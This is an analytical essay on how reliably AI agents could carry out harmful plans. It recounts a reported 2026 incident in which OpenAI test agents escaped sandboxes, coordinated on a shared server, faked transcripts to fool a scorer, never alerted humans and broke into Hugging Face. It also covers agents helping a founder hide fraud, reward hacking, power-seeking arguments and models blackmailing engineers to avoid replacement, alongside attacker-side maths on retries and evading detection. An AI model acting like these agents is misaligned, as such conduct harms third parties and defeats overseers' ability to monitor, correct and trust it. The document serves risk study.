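Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models a total of 23,392 times on 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. The best were DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, and the researchers acknowledge that the leading closed models are probably more reliable. Average success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 60% on tasks of up to half an hour. It was 51% on tasks of up to two hours and 52% on longer ones.

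The paper concludes that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer, meaning faster than it would under a constant hazard. Its figures give this limited support. A constant hazard predicts that Qwen3 30B, one of the paper's examples, would succeed on 33% of the tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but it succeeded on only 22%. When the same formula is applied to all ten models, though, only two fall below their predictions at that length, one of them by a small margin. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 85%, above its predicted 74%. For about half the models, success did fall faster than predicted between the first two groups of tasks, but after that the decline mostly slowed.

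The type of work affected agents' performance more than its length did. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks, average scores in programming fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while those in document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes took an agent just four to eight actions. A project that takes a person a long time may therefore give an agent fewer chances to go wrong than its length would lead us to expect.

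Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured task length in dependent steps instead of human time. The study tested nine models in 10,664 runs. Six were open models, the largest being DeepSeek V3, and three were commercial (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku). All nine were small or old by 2026 standards. The tasks were artificial, such as tracking several account balances through a series of transactions. A geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task.

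Some of Mittal's other results fit a constant hazard less well. Accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after their first error. In the task most like real agent work, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links, seeing each link only after reaching the one before. DeepSeek V3 succeeded every time with four links, 67% of the time with eight, and 27% of the time with sixteen. A constant hazard that gave 67% with eight links would give 45% with sixteen. Mittal's projections for well-known tests deserve no weight, because they don't follow from the stated figures. At a reliability of 0.61 per step, an agent would get through eight steps about 2% of the time, not the projected 42%.

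In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They used *HORIZON*, a set of tests for diagnosing failures, and lengthened the tasks by adding one subtask at a time. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5. Success held up fairly well for the first few subtasks and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and later in databases and operating systems. Many failures came from bad plans for part of the task or from the agent forgetting instructions.

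Part of the disagreement comes from these different ways of measuring length. Success rates fell fastest when an agent had to carry out an uninterrupted series of steps and nothing outside the agent revealed its mistakes. Ordinary tasks of one or two hours often include chances to test the work and fix it, so a wrong step doesn't necessarily make the agent fail.

### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

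An agent that can retry a failed stage even once is much more likely to complete a plan, though it makes mistakes just as often on each attempt. If a plan has five stages and the agent has an 80% chance of completing each one, it completes the whole plan 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. If it can retry each stage once, its chance of completing a stage rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and its chance of completing the plan rises to 0.96⁵, or 82%.

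This calculation assumes that the agent always notices when a stage has failed. If it notices only half the time, its chance of completing each stage is 88% and its chance of completing the whole plan is 53%. An agent that never notices gains nothing from being allowed to retry.

Agents are weak at noticing whether they have succeeded. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, cites a study of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably improve results, partly because the agents couldn't tell which attempts had solved the task. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a simple memory aid, a place to write notes, but on long tasks it made six of the ten models they tested worse and did not clearly help any of the others.

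Developers can also break a long task into short ones and restart the agent for each. Khanal and colleagues estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 80% towards 93%, its rate on the shortest tasks. But with a 93% chance of completing each short task, it would complete a chain of ten only about 48% of the time, unless somebody checked each one and repeated those that failed.

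In some harmful work, an agent can tell when it has failed because a program crashes or a payment doesn't arrive. It is much harder to recover from making a colleague suspicious, because the colleague has good reason to hide the suspicion. Mistakes are therefore easier to correct in the technical stages of a plan than in stages that depend on trust. A human partner who can recognise failure would also remove much of the agent's disadvantage.

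### When does trying again help?

An attacker may also be able to repeat the entire plan. If a plan has a 10% chance of working and each attempt is independent of the others, then the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

An agent that fails nine times out of ten is likely to succeed at least once in 20 attempts. Few human plotters get that many, but an agent's attempts may be cheap and quick, and an operator can run many copies at once.

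The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that attempts are independent. The 10% could mean that every plan has a one-in-ten chance each time the agent tries it, or that one plan in ten always works and the other nine never do. In the second case, the chance of success stays at 10% however many times the agent tries the same plan. In an intermediate case, where half the plans never work and the other half work 20% of the time, the chance of success after 20 attempts is 49%.

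In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved about a third, and sometimes solved the rest, so chance explained only some of its failures. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks it sometimes solved, its overall success rate would be 50%. If each attempt at any task had an independent 50% chance of success, twenty attempts would almost guarantee a success. Here, twenty attempts would raise the rate only to about 67%, because retries would not help with the third of tasks that the agent could never do.

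Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses. If a model misjudges how a bank checks identity documents, a thousand copies will probably make the same mistake at that bank. Sending them to a thousand different banks helps if some have weaker checks, but not if the model lacks a skill the plan needs at every bank, such as holding a convincing conversation. In that case, a different model, a human adviser or new information may help more than any number of further attempts.

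Shared mistakes also make the results more extreme. If 100 independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, about ten will probably succeed, and more than 20 successes would be very unlikely. If all 100 attempts succeed or fail together, there is a 90% chance that none succeed and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of successes is the same in both cases, but in the second, defenders would face successful attacks less often and many more of them at once.

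### What happens after a failure?

Repeated attempts also give people repeated chances to catch the attacker. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failure ends the campaign, for instance because the police make an arrest or a company closes the account. The attacker can succeed straight away, or fail, get away with it and be back at the start. The chance S of ever succeeding therefore satisfies:

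S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + d − pd)

With p at 10%, the attacker eventually succeeds 27% of the time if d is 30%, but 85% of the time if d is 2%. The table shows other combinations.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Each failure has a 2% chance of ending the campaign | Each failure has a 30% chance | Every failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 3% | 1% |
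| 10% | 85% | 27% | 10% |
| 50% | 98% | 77% | 50% |

An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries and usually escapes notice is more likely to succeed eventually than one that succeeds once in ten tries but faces good detection. For many kinds of harm, the chance of getting caught therefore limits the danger more than the agent's error rate does. Defenders can often raise that chance themselves by monitoring for failed attempts and acting on them quickly, whereas the agent's competence depends largely on its developer.

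The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that the attacker can continue indefinitely. The chance of success is lower if attempts share the same blind spots or the attacker has limited money. It can be higher if the agent or its operator learns why an attempt failed. Defenders learn too, so an agent's unreliability makes people safer when a bungled attempt leads a company to repair the weakness that a later attempt would have used.

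The value of d also depends on who controls the model, as well as on who is watching, because detection does not always end a campaign. Prison stops a human attacker for years, but a company that closes an account may stop only one copy of an agent, and a human operator can open another account or switch to a model that runs on private computers. An agent that acts on its own is easier to stop if its developer controls every copy, because the developer could shut them all down after detecting one failure.

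### Which harms forgive failure?

Unreliability does little to limit mass fraud, because most people who see through a false message delete it. It also does little to limit the search for software flaws, because an agent can examine a copy of a program in private and fail thousands of times without alerting anyone. It limits an agent more when it tries to break into a closely watched network, where failures leave traces.

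Spying like Aldrich Ames's is close to the opposite extreme. He spied for nine years, or roughly 2,250 working days. If a spy had even a 0.1% chance of exposure each day, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.999^2,250, or about 11%. An agent that made one revealing mistake a month would not last that long. The September 11 attacks also left little room for failure, because they depended on surprise and a failed first attempt would have ruined the next. Work on biological weapons falls in between, because a group can fail in private but each failure uses up time, money and materials.

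The argument from multiplied errors is weakest when the harmful act is short. Andreas Lubitz needed only days of preparation because his job had already put him in a cockpit. With the log-logistic curve used above, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at a one-hour task about 82% of the time. Long plans matter most to an actor that has to gain access first, so that agent wouldn't need one to do damage if people had already given it control of something dangerous.

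Success rates in tests of agents can also understate the harm an agent could do, because they count partial success as failure. An agent that tried to disable the computers of ten hospitals and disabled six would have failed its task. In the tests by Khanal and colleagues, the average score for partial progress on the longest tasks was 0.59, somewhat higher than the rate of complete success. A badly executed attack can even do more harm than the attackers planned, as NotPetya may have done when it spread beyond Ukraine.

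### Harm that nobody intended

Unreliability can cause harm even when an agent has no hostile plan. Wang and colleagues describe an incident from *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues' 2026 study of agents running on an email-based system called OpenClaw. The agents kept saving large email attachments and adding to their own memory files until the mail server could no longer provide service. Each action was reasonable on its own, but the agents had no lasting record of how much they had already stored, so they carried on as normal.

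This failure required no advanced planning, and better planning in the ordinary sense might not have prevented it. The agents didn't notice the running total, as a person probably would have from a warning message or a slow computer. Other blunders come from doing sensible things in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues describe a database agent that deletes the backup before it has finished moving the data, so the data are lost if the move fails.

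An agent that causes harm by mistake doesn't choose the most damaging target, hide its tracks or adapt when people try to stop it. It will therefore usually do less harm than an equally capable agent that has the same access and intends harm. But mistakes can happen during any of an agent's ordinary tasks, which vastly outnumber attempts at sabotage. If one task in 100,000 led to $50,000 of damage, ten million tasks a day would cause $5 million of damage a day, even without a malicious user or misaligned goal.

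Greater reliability reduces accidental harm only if people don't respond by taking more risks. If an agent's rate of harmful errors halved but people gave it three times as much work, the number of errors would rise by half. Each error could also do more damage if people gave the agent wider permissions. Limits on what an agent can delete, spend or shut down without approval reduce the damage it can do, whether by mistake or on purpose.

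## What harm have AI agents done so far?

The best-documented case of AI agents doing serious harm that nobody had asked for happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software. Hundreds of them went outside the test, worked together for days and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data sets.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and three outside researchers published their own findings the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its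 models worth about $400,000 and could remove non-public information from their report.

### An impossible test

OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym. Each agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it got in. The instructions ruled out every other method. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't give an attacker enough access to reach the flag.

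On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of those that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI describes as "highly persistent". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with hacking.

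Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But they all downloaded software from the same internal server, and they discovered they could leave notes for one another there. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that this kind of behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research systems more than two months before the attack. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and replaced the server, which wiped the notes, then restarted its tests on 7 July. In his interview *Ajeya Cotra*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says that OpenAI's report suggests the staff who handled the outage knew about the security flaw but not about the messages.

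### From a request for help to a division of labour

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a note on the new server asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent an average of almost 60 messages and files each.

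Within an hour of the first note, one agent had suggested how the test generated its flags. A few hours later, another agent, which had got its flag from the target program, confirmed that this method produced the correct flag. Any of the agents could then have submitted a correct flag without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through an attack. They therefore set out to make it look as if their attacks had succeeded. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so flags obtained without an attack would have passed.

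The next morning, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget found the board. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and handed over the work. The successor pursued three approaches: replacing the target program with an easier one, tampering with the transcripts, and tampering with the scoring. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

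The agents also developed rules for sharing things. A resource had an "owner", and any agent could veto a plan or ask others to hold off. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher for access to some data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first agent obeyed. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents began using cryptographic signatures to prove who they were. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, then went ahead because nobody had replied.

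### The attack

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted data set on the site that might hold useful records of similar tests, and asked the board whether anyone had login details. On 10 July another agent found two working logins that somebody had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Less than 12 hours later, one of them could run its own programs on a server, and the group spread from there through the company's systems. Coordinators assigned agents to separate parts of the work. About 700 agents took part in total.

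They already had the answers to their tasks, so most were looking for something else. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. By the model's count, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or reach it, 89 were interested in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Many had no clear idea how the break-in would help and hoped to find something interesting.

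At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later it announced that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. OpenAI found out when its staff, after an internal investigation, asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and learned that it had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

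The agents had got into private database records and private code and shared them on the board. According to Hugging Face's own report, which Patel quotes, they had also spread programs over 11 machines and set them up to restart themselves. Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its core clusters (groups of linked computers). The agents had also taken over a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on outside services.

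The agents could have done more damage. One noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but did not, citing the ethical risk. It did keep using stolen login details. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

A second break-in followed at OpenAI itself, where agents gained full administrator control of a research cluster between 13 and 19 July. Cotra told Patel that, according to OpenAI's report, these agents had found the earlier messages and built on them, and had replaced target programs with their own versions, which the earlier group never did. Their activity was so conspicuous that OpenAI's security staff soon noticed and shut them down. Patel thinks many of them ran on models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, but Dubach reports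 that OpenAI said Astra was not involved in the incident.

### How reliable is the account?

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to notice. One reported differences between two sets of data that it had made up. Another's summary of an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face's systems did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have caught it if it had.

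The data also nearly misled the researchers. They later discovered that the transcripts they used on their first visit covered only about 30% of the agents on the board. They pieced together the large joint projects only on their third visit, with data that included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent ran one command while the record showed another. All the fakes the researchers found were obvious small tests, but a better fake would have been harder to find.

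OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The researchers examined events up to 13 July, so they did not study the break-in at OpenAI's own cluster, and they had agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how it had trained the models. The evidence for the main events is still fairly strong, because Hugging Face observed the attack as its target and the messages survive. Claims about why the agents acted, or how well they cooperated, depend much more on the AI model's interpretation of the transcripts.

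### How well did the agents plan?

For about five days, the agents kept to one aim, which was to get the scorer to accept a false success. They changed methods when one failed and built tools that other agents improved. Cotra told Patel that a year earlier, cheating by agents had typically lasted minutes, and that the most ambitious cases in METR's Frontier Risk Report had lasted hours. Five days is within the range of human planning, though at the short end. The plan's continuity depended more on the group than on any one agent. Agents came and went, but the group kept to its aim because they left notes, handed over unfinished work and recruited newcomers.

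Some of the projects required an agent to risk failing its own test. To learn how the scorer worked, for instance, an agent could set up a script to message the board when the scorer collected the agent's flag. By then the agent would have submitted its answer and stopped running, so only other agents could benefit, and a faulty script might make it fail the test. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left. In another project, a coordinator told an agent to go ahead only "if you accept permadeath". One agent promised to take part, then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent appears to have given in.

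This was less selfless than the agents' own word for it, "sacrifice", suggests. Many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen a copied flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The agent that had invented the scripts backed out of a riskier version when its own turn came. It put the chance of ruining its result at perhaps more than 20% and the chance of a benefit at less than 5%. Even so, the group could run experiments that a lone agent could not, and it could find volunteers for them with a few messages, whereas a human gang could rarely ask its members to volunteer in this way.

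The agents' judgement was much worse than their technical work. Within hours they had a method that would have passed the test, but they then spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist. The mistake was understandable, since the paper described the check and their instructions said other methods would fail. They also had no easy way to find out that the check did not exist, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer. Against Hugging Face, where they could see at once whether something had worked, they made progress within hours. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents do best when progress is easy to check.

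They also drew firm conclusions from very little evidence. Their sandboxes sometimes crashed and restarted without warning, and several agents claimed to have found a pattern. One used its theory to persuade others to hurry an experiment before the next wave of restarts, which did not come when it had predicted. The investigators found no sign that the attack on Hugging Face had taught the agents anything useful for tricking the scorer, so it failed by the agents' own standard, but Hugging Face still had to deal with the damage.

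The agents worked hard to deceive an automatic scorer but made little effort to hide from people. When they did hide, they rarely planned beyond the next obstacle. One, for example, gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description. Aldrich Ames would not have lasted nine years as a spy if he had been this careless. The agents went unnoticed for days mainly because nobody at OpenAI was looking.

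None of the agents reported the others, either. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and it decided against it each time. Human conspiracies of this size seldom stay secret. If each of 1,200 people independently had a 0.1% chance of informing on the rest, the chance that nobody did would be about 30% (0.999^1,200). At 1% each, it would be less than one in 100,000. Nearly all of these agents were copies of a single model with similar instructions, so if one stayed silent, the others were much more likely to stay silent too.

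### Other break-ins during tests

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's have attacked outsiders. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One, Claude Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites. Probing can be a step towards breaking in, but it does no damage by itself.

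Cheating seems to be common among AI models. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* mentions a study of hacking tests in which every model that the UK's AI Security Institute examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. Most such cheating harms nobody, but it becomes dangerous when the easiest way to cheat is to break into somebody else's computers, as it was in July. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up unauthorised message boards.

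### When people supply the plan

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that spies it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, and that people stepped in at only about four to six important points in each operation.

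People did most of the strategic planning, which these figures don't show, even though the agents did most of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that ran the agents and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. They also decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, and which data to take. The agents planned the steps in between. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates about its own product, and outsiders can't easily check them.

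The agents were unreliable in this case too. Claude sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The spies could check its results and discard the bad ones, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face had only each other to correct them. But because people were choosing the targets, Anthropic was able to cut them off by closing their accounts.

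### Comparing the cases with human attackers

The table compares the four main cases with the human yardstick. The skill comparisons are rough judgements because no human team attempted the same break-ins.

| Case | Harm done | Duration | Skill in human terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Private data exposed; a core cluster wiped and rebuilt | About three days from the first login details to the lockout | A capable criminal hacking group with poor judgement |
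| Break-in at OpenAI | Full control of one research cluster | Up to six days | A skilled insider who makes little effort to hide |
| Anthropic's tests | Break-ins at three organisations; a malicious package on 15 systems | Separate tests, the earliest in April 2026 | A competent lone hacker |
| Espionage with Claude Code | Break-ins at a few of about 30 targets | About ten days from Anthropic's discovery to the end of its investigation | State spies who need far fewer staff |

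The harm in these cases consisted of stolen data and lost working time, which is far less serious than the $10 billion of damage that NotPetya caused, and less serious still than the killings by Breivik or Lubitz. The attack on Hugging Face was more notable for its speed. The agents went from finding login details to spreading through the company's servers in under two days, while the Russian officers behind NotPetya prepared for months.

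Comparing one agent with one person is harder. The break-in at a single company involved seven hundred agents, a very large team by human standards, and Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some goals that no agent of similar ability would have reached alone. But a few agents made the breakthroughs. One found both the login details and the way to read files, and another was the first to run its own programs on a server. This suggests that a single agent could do a skilled hacker's work at certain stages, though each of these agents used what others had already learned.

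### Halfway to takeover, or a badly run test?

In an online post that Platformer quotes, Cotra concluded from the investigation that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She meant that agents had gone more than half the distance from the kind of cheating they had done six months before to a takeover, not that a takeover was more than 50% likely.

She expects the remaining steps to happen inside an AI company. If agents became more ambitious, cooperative and deceptive by another jump of the same size, they might try hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside the company that made them. She thought leading agents could probably do this within six months. The hidden group could then recruit each new, more capable model and weaken the systems that might expose it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shares some of this fear. Platformer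 quotes him as worrying that AI systems coordinate better than people and move much faster.

Other accounts focus more on how OpenAI ran its tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, points to large gaps in monitoring and governance. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the models were working under reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the protections on its commercial products would have detected the attack.

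This explanation has considerable support. The attack needed impossible tasks, a server that let isolated agents communicate, missing filters and several days in which nobody read the messages. If any one of these had been absent, the attack might not have happened. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, but they too thought that the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Once people noticed the intruders, both Hugging Face and OpenAI were able to shut them out.

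But faulty tests don't explain why hundreds of agents attacked a third party as well as they explain how the agents got the opportunity. Cotra points to another of OpenAI's tests, an impossible biology task, in which an agent also broke out of its environment and cheated. OpenAI had fixed the flaw that gave agents control of its server in early July, but within days they were exchanging messages on the replacement. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the attack was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) as of security. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says in Platformer that no company has a robust solution.

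Cotra's figure of 50% is still hard to defend as a measurement. To get from this attack to a takeover, agents would have to stay hidden for months, survive an active search, keep control of enough computers and eventually overcome organised human resistance. These steps are different in kind from the ones the agents managed, so the events of July show little about how hard they would be. Her narrower claim, that agents may soon be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, has better support, because agents did gain full control of part of OpenAI's systems. Patel argues that the public evidence doesn't rule out a hidden deployment after 12 July, although he doubts there was one.

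Cotra told Patel that the agents may have been so careless about people because of what they happened to have read. They took their ideas about the scorer from a paper that described an automatic check, and she suspects they would have worked just as hard to deceive human reviewers if the paper had described those instead. The same models can discuss people's feelings and motives at length with users, so they have some understanding of how people think. But they might still have failed to deceive reviewers. In METR's earlier exercise at Anthropic, the best models could hardly tell which plans would get past the company's oversight.

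Researchers could test Cotra's explanation by giving the same model other impossible tasks and telling it that people would check the results. For now they can't, because OpenAI has encrypted the model and told the investigators that its own researchers have no access to it either. Cotra considers this a mistake, because researchers could learn the most about why the damage happened by studying the model that did the most of it.

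## Would an agent with the capacity for harm use it?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how a scorer worked, and one could have deleted the company's machines but held back. To do as much harm as Breivik or Ames, an agent would have to do something much worse. It might do so because a person told it to, because its training had rewarded success by any means, or because it had worked out that money and freedom from oversight would help with almost any goal.

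### When a person supplies the aim

An agent with no harmful aims of its own can still do harm by following its user's instructions, unless it notices the harm and refuses. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* with a fictional founder who has paid himself $35,000 while closing down his company. He gives the agent on his laptop office jobs that look routine, such as notifying investors and tidying a spreadsheet, but that together hide the payment.

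Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. Another model judged whether the agent had altered company records in ways that could hide evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in every run, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Across all the models, agents altered records this way in 119 of 260 runs, or 46%. The researchers were looking for scenarios in which agents fail, so this figure doesn't estimate how often real fraudsters would get help. The differences between models are still worrying, because a fraudster can try several and use whichever complies most often.

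Models that helped generally seemed not to have recognised the harm. GPT-5.5 behaved differently from run to run. In one, it did everything the founder asked until he wanted false board minutes. In another, it refused to send the investors their notice, and in a third, it warned the investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. A more perceptive agent would be harder to fool, but a determined user can train an open-weight model not to refuse, and that user's propensity for harm then matters more than the agent's.

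### When training rewards success by any means

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, including behaviour nobody wanted. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini) describes a system that earned points in a boat-racing game and steered in circles to collect them instead of trying to win. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view and blocked its view by putting a bucket over its head.

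These tricks hurt nobody, but an agent would have a motive for harm if it learned a more general lesson from them, such as to get the reward whatever stands in the way. Denison and colleagues looked for such a lesson in a 2024 experiment, described in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026). They trained language models in a series of environments with more and more scope for cheating. Some models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating and harmful behaviour did not eliminate it.

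The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence in one respect, because nobody set it up to test whether agents would cheat. But outsiders don't know how OpenAI trained those agents, so the link to rewards is an inference. An agent with this motive would have no interest in casualties for their own sake. It would be more like an employee who breaks any rule to meet a target than like Breivik, and the harm it did would depend on what happened to be in its way.

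### When almost any goal is a reason to seek power

The conference-organising agent in the earlier example would have had reasons to collect money and avoid suspension even if its task had been different. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals may pursue the same intermediate goals, because those intermediate goals help achieve a wide range of final goals.

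Thorstad sets out Carlsmith's version of the argument, which covers the years up to 2070, in six premises:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
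5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the premises about alignment and power-seeking. If power helps with most goals, misaligned agents will tend to seek it, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve. The argument also needs what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Otherwise, a sufficiently intelligent agent might give up bad goals. Some philosophers think that real general intelligence includes reflecting on one's goals and correcting them. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such reflection.

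*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, applies the argument to the generalist agents that companies are now trying to build. As Uuk and colleagues summarise it, training agents to maximise reward could unintentionally make them misaligned. Such agents would try to preserve themselves because survival serves many other goals, and skill at deception, programming and long-term planning would help them evade control. On this view, reward hacking and power-seeking could have the same origin.

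Thorstad's main objection is that the argument infers what an agent would do from what would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may likewise have several goals that limit one another. The argument's conclusion follows only if agents would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. Small faults in training are not enough to show that they would. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but very unlikely to overthrow anyone.

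He also argues that language models understand human values too well to make crude mistakes like those of the boat-racing system. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o answered that it would not and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that gives a moral answer in conversation may act differently when it has tools and a task to finish.

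Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial reply in defense of instrumental convergence. He assumes that we know nothing about an agent's final goals and asks what an agent with randomly chosen goals would do. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another lets the agent choose between two different outcomes. If the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will take the second door two times out of three. If the second door offered 99 outcomes, it would take it 99% of the time. Most such agents would therefore choose power, in the sense of having more options. But if both doors offered two outcomes, we could not predict which one the agent would take.

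Tarsney proves that in many possible choices, nobody can rank the options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He concludes that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Human-level agents would seldom have that chance, so the argument is least informative about them. Real agents' goals also aren't random. Bales and colleagues point out that what matters is whether power serves the goals AI systems actually end up with, which depend on how people train them.

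But an agent could be as harmful as a dangerous person even if the premises about humanity as a whole are false. A bank robber is dangerous without wanting to rule the world. Even if Thorstad is right about catastrophe, an agent could do serious damage by stealing money or sabotaging its replacement. Whether it would do so depends in large part on how strong its scruples are when they conflict with its goals, and researchers can test that.

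### Agents that faced replacement

The best-known test is Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which covered 16 leading models. Each model worked for a fictional company and could read its emails, which revealed that the company's aims now conflicted with the model's goal or that another system was about to replace the model (*I must delete the evidence*, 2026). Many models acted against the company. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

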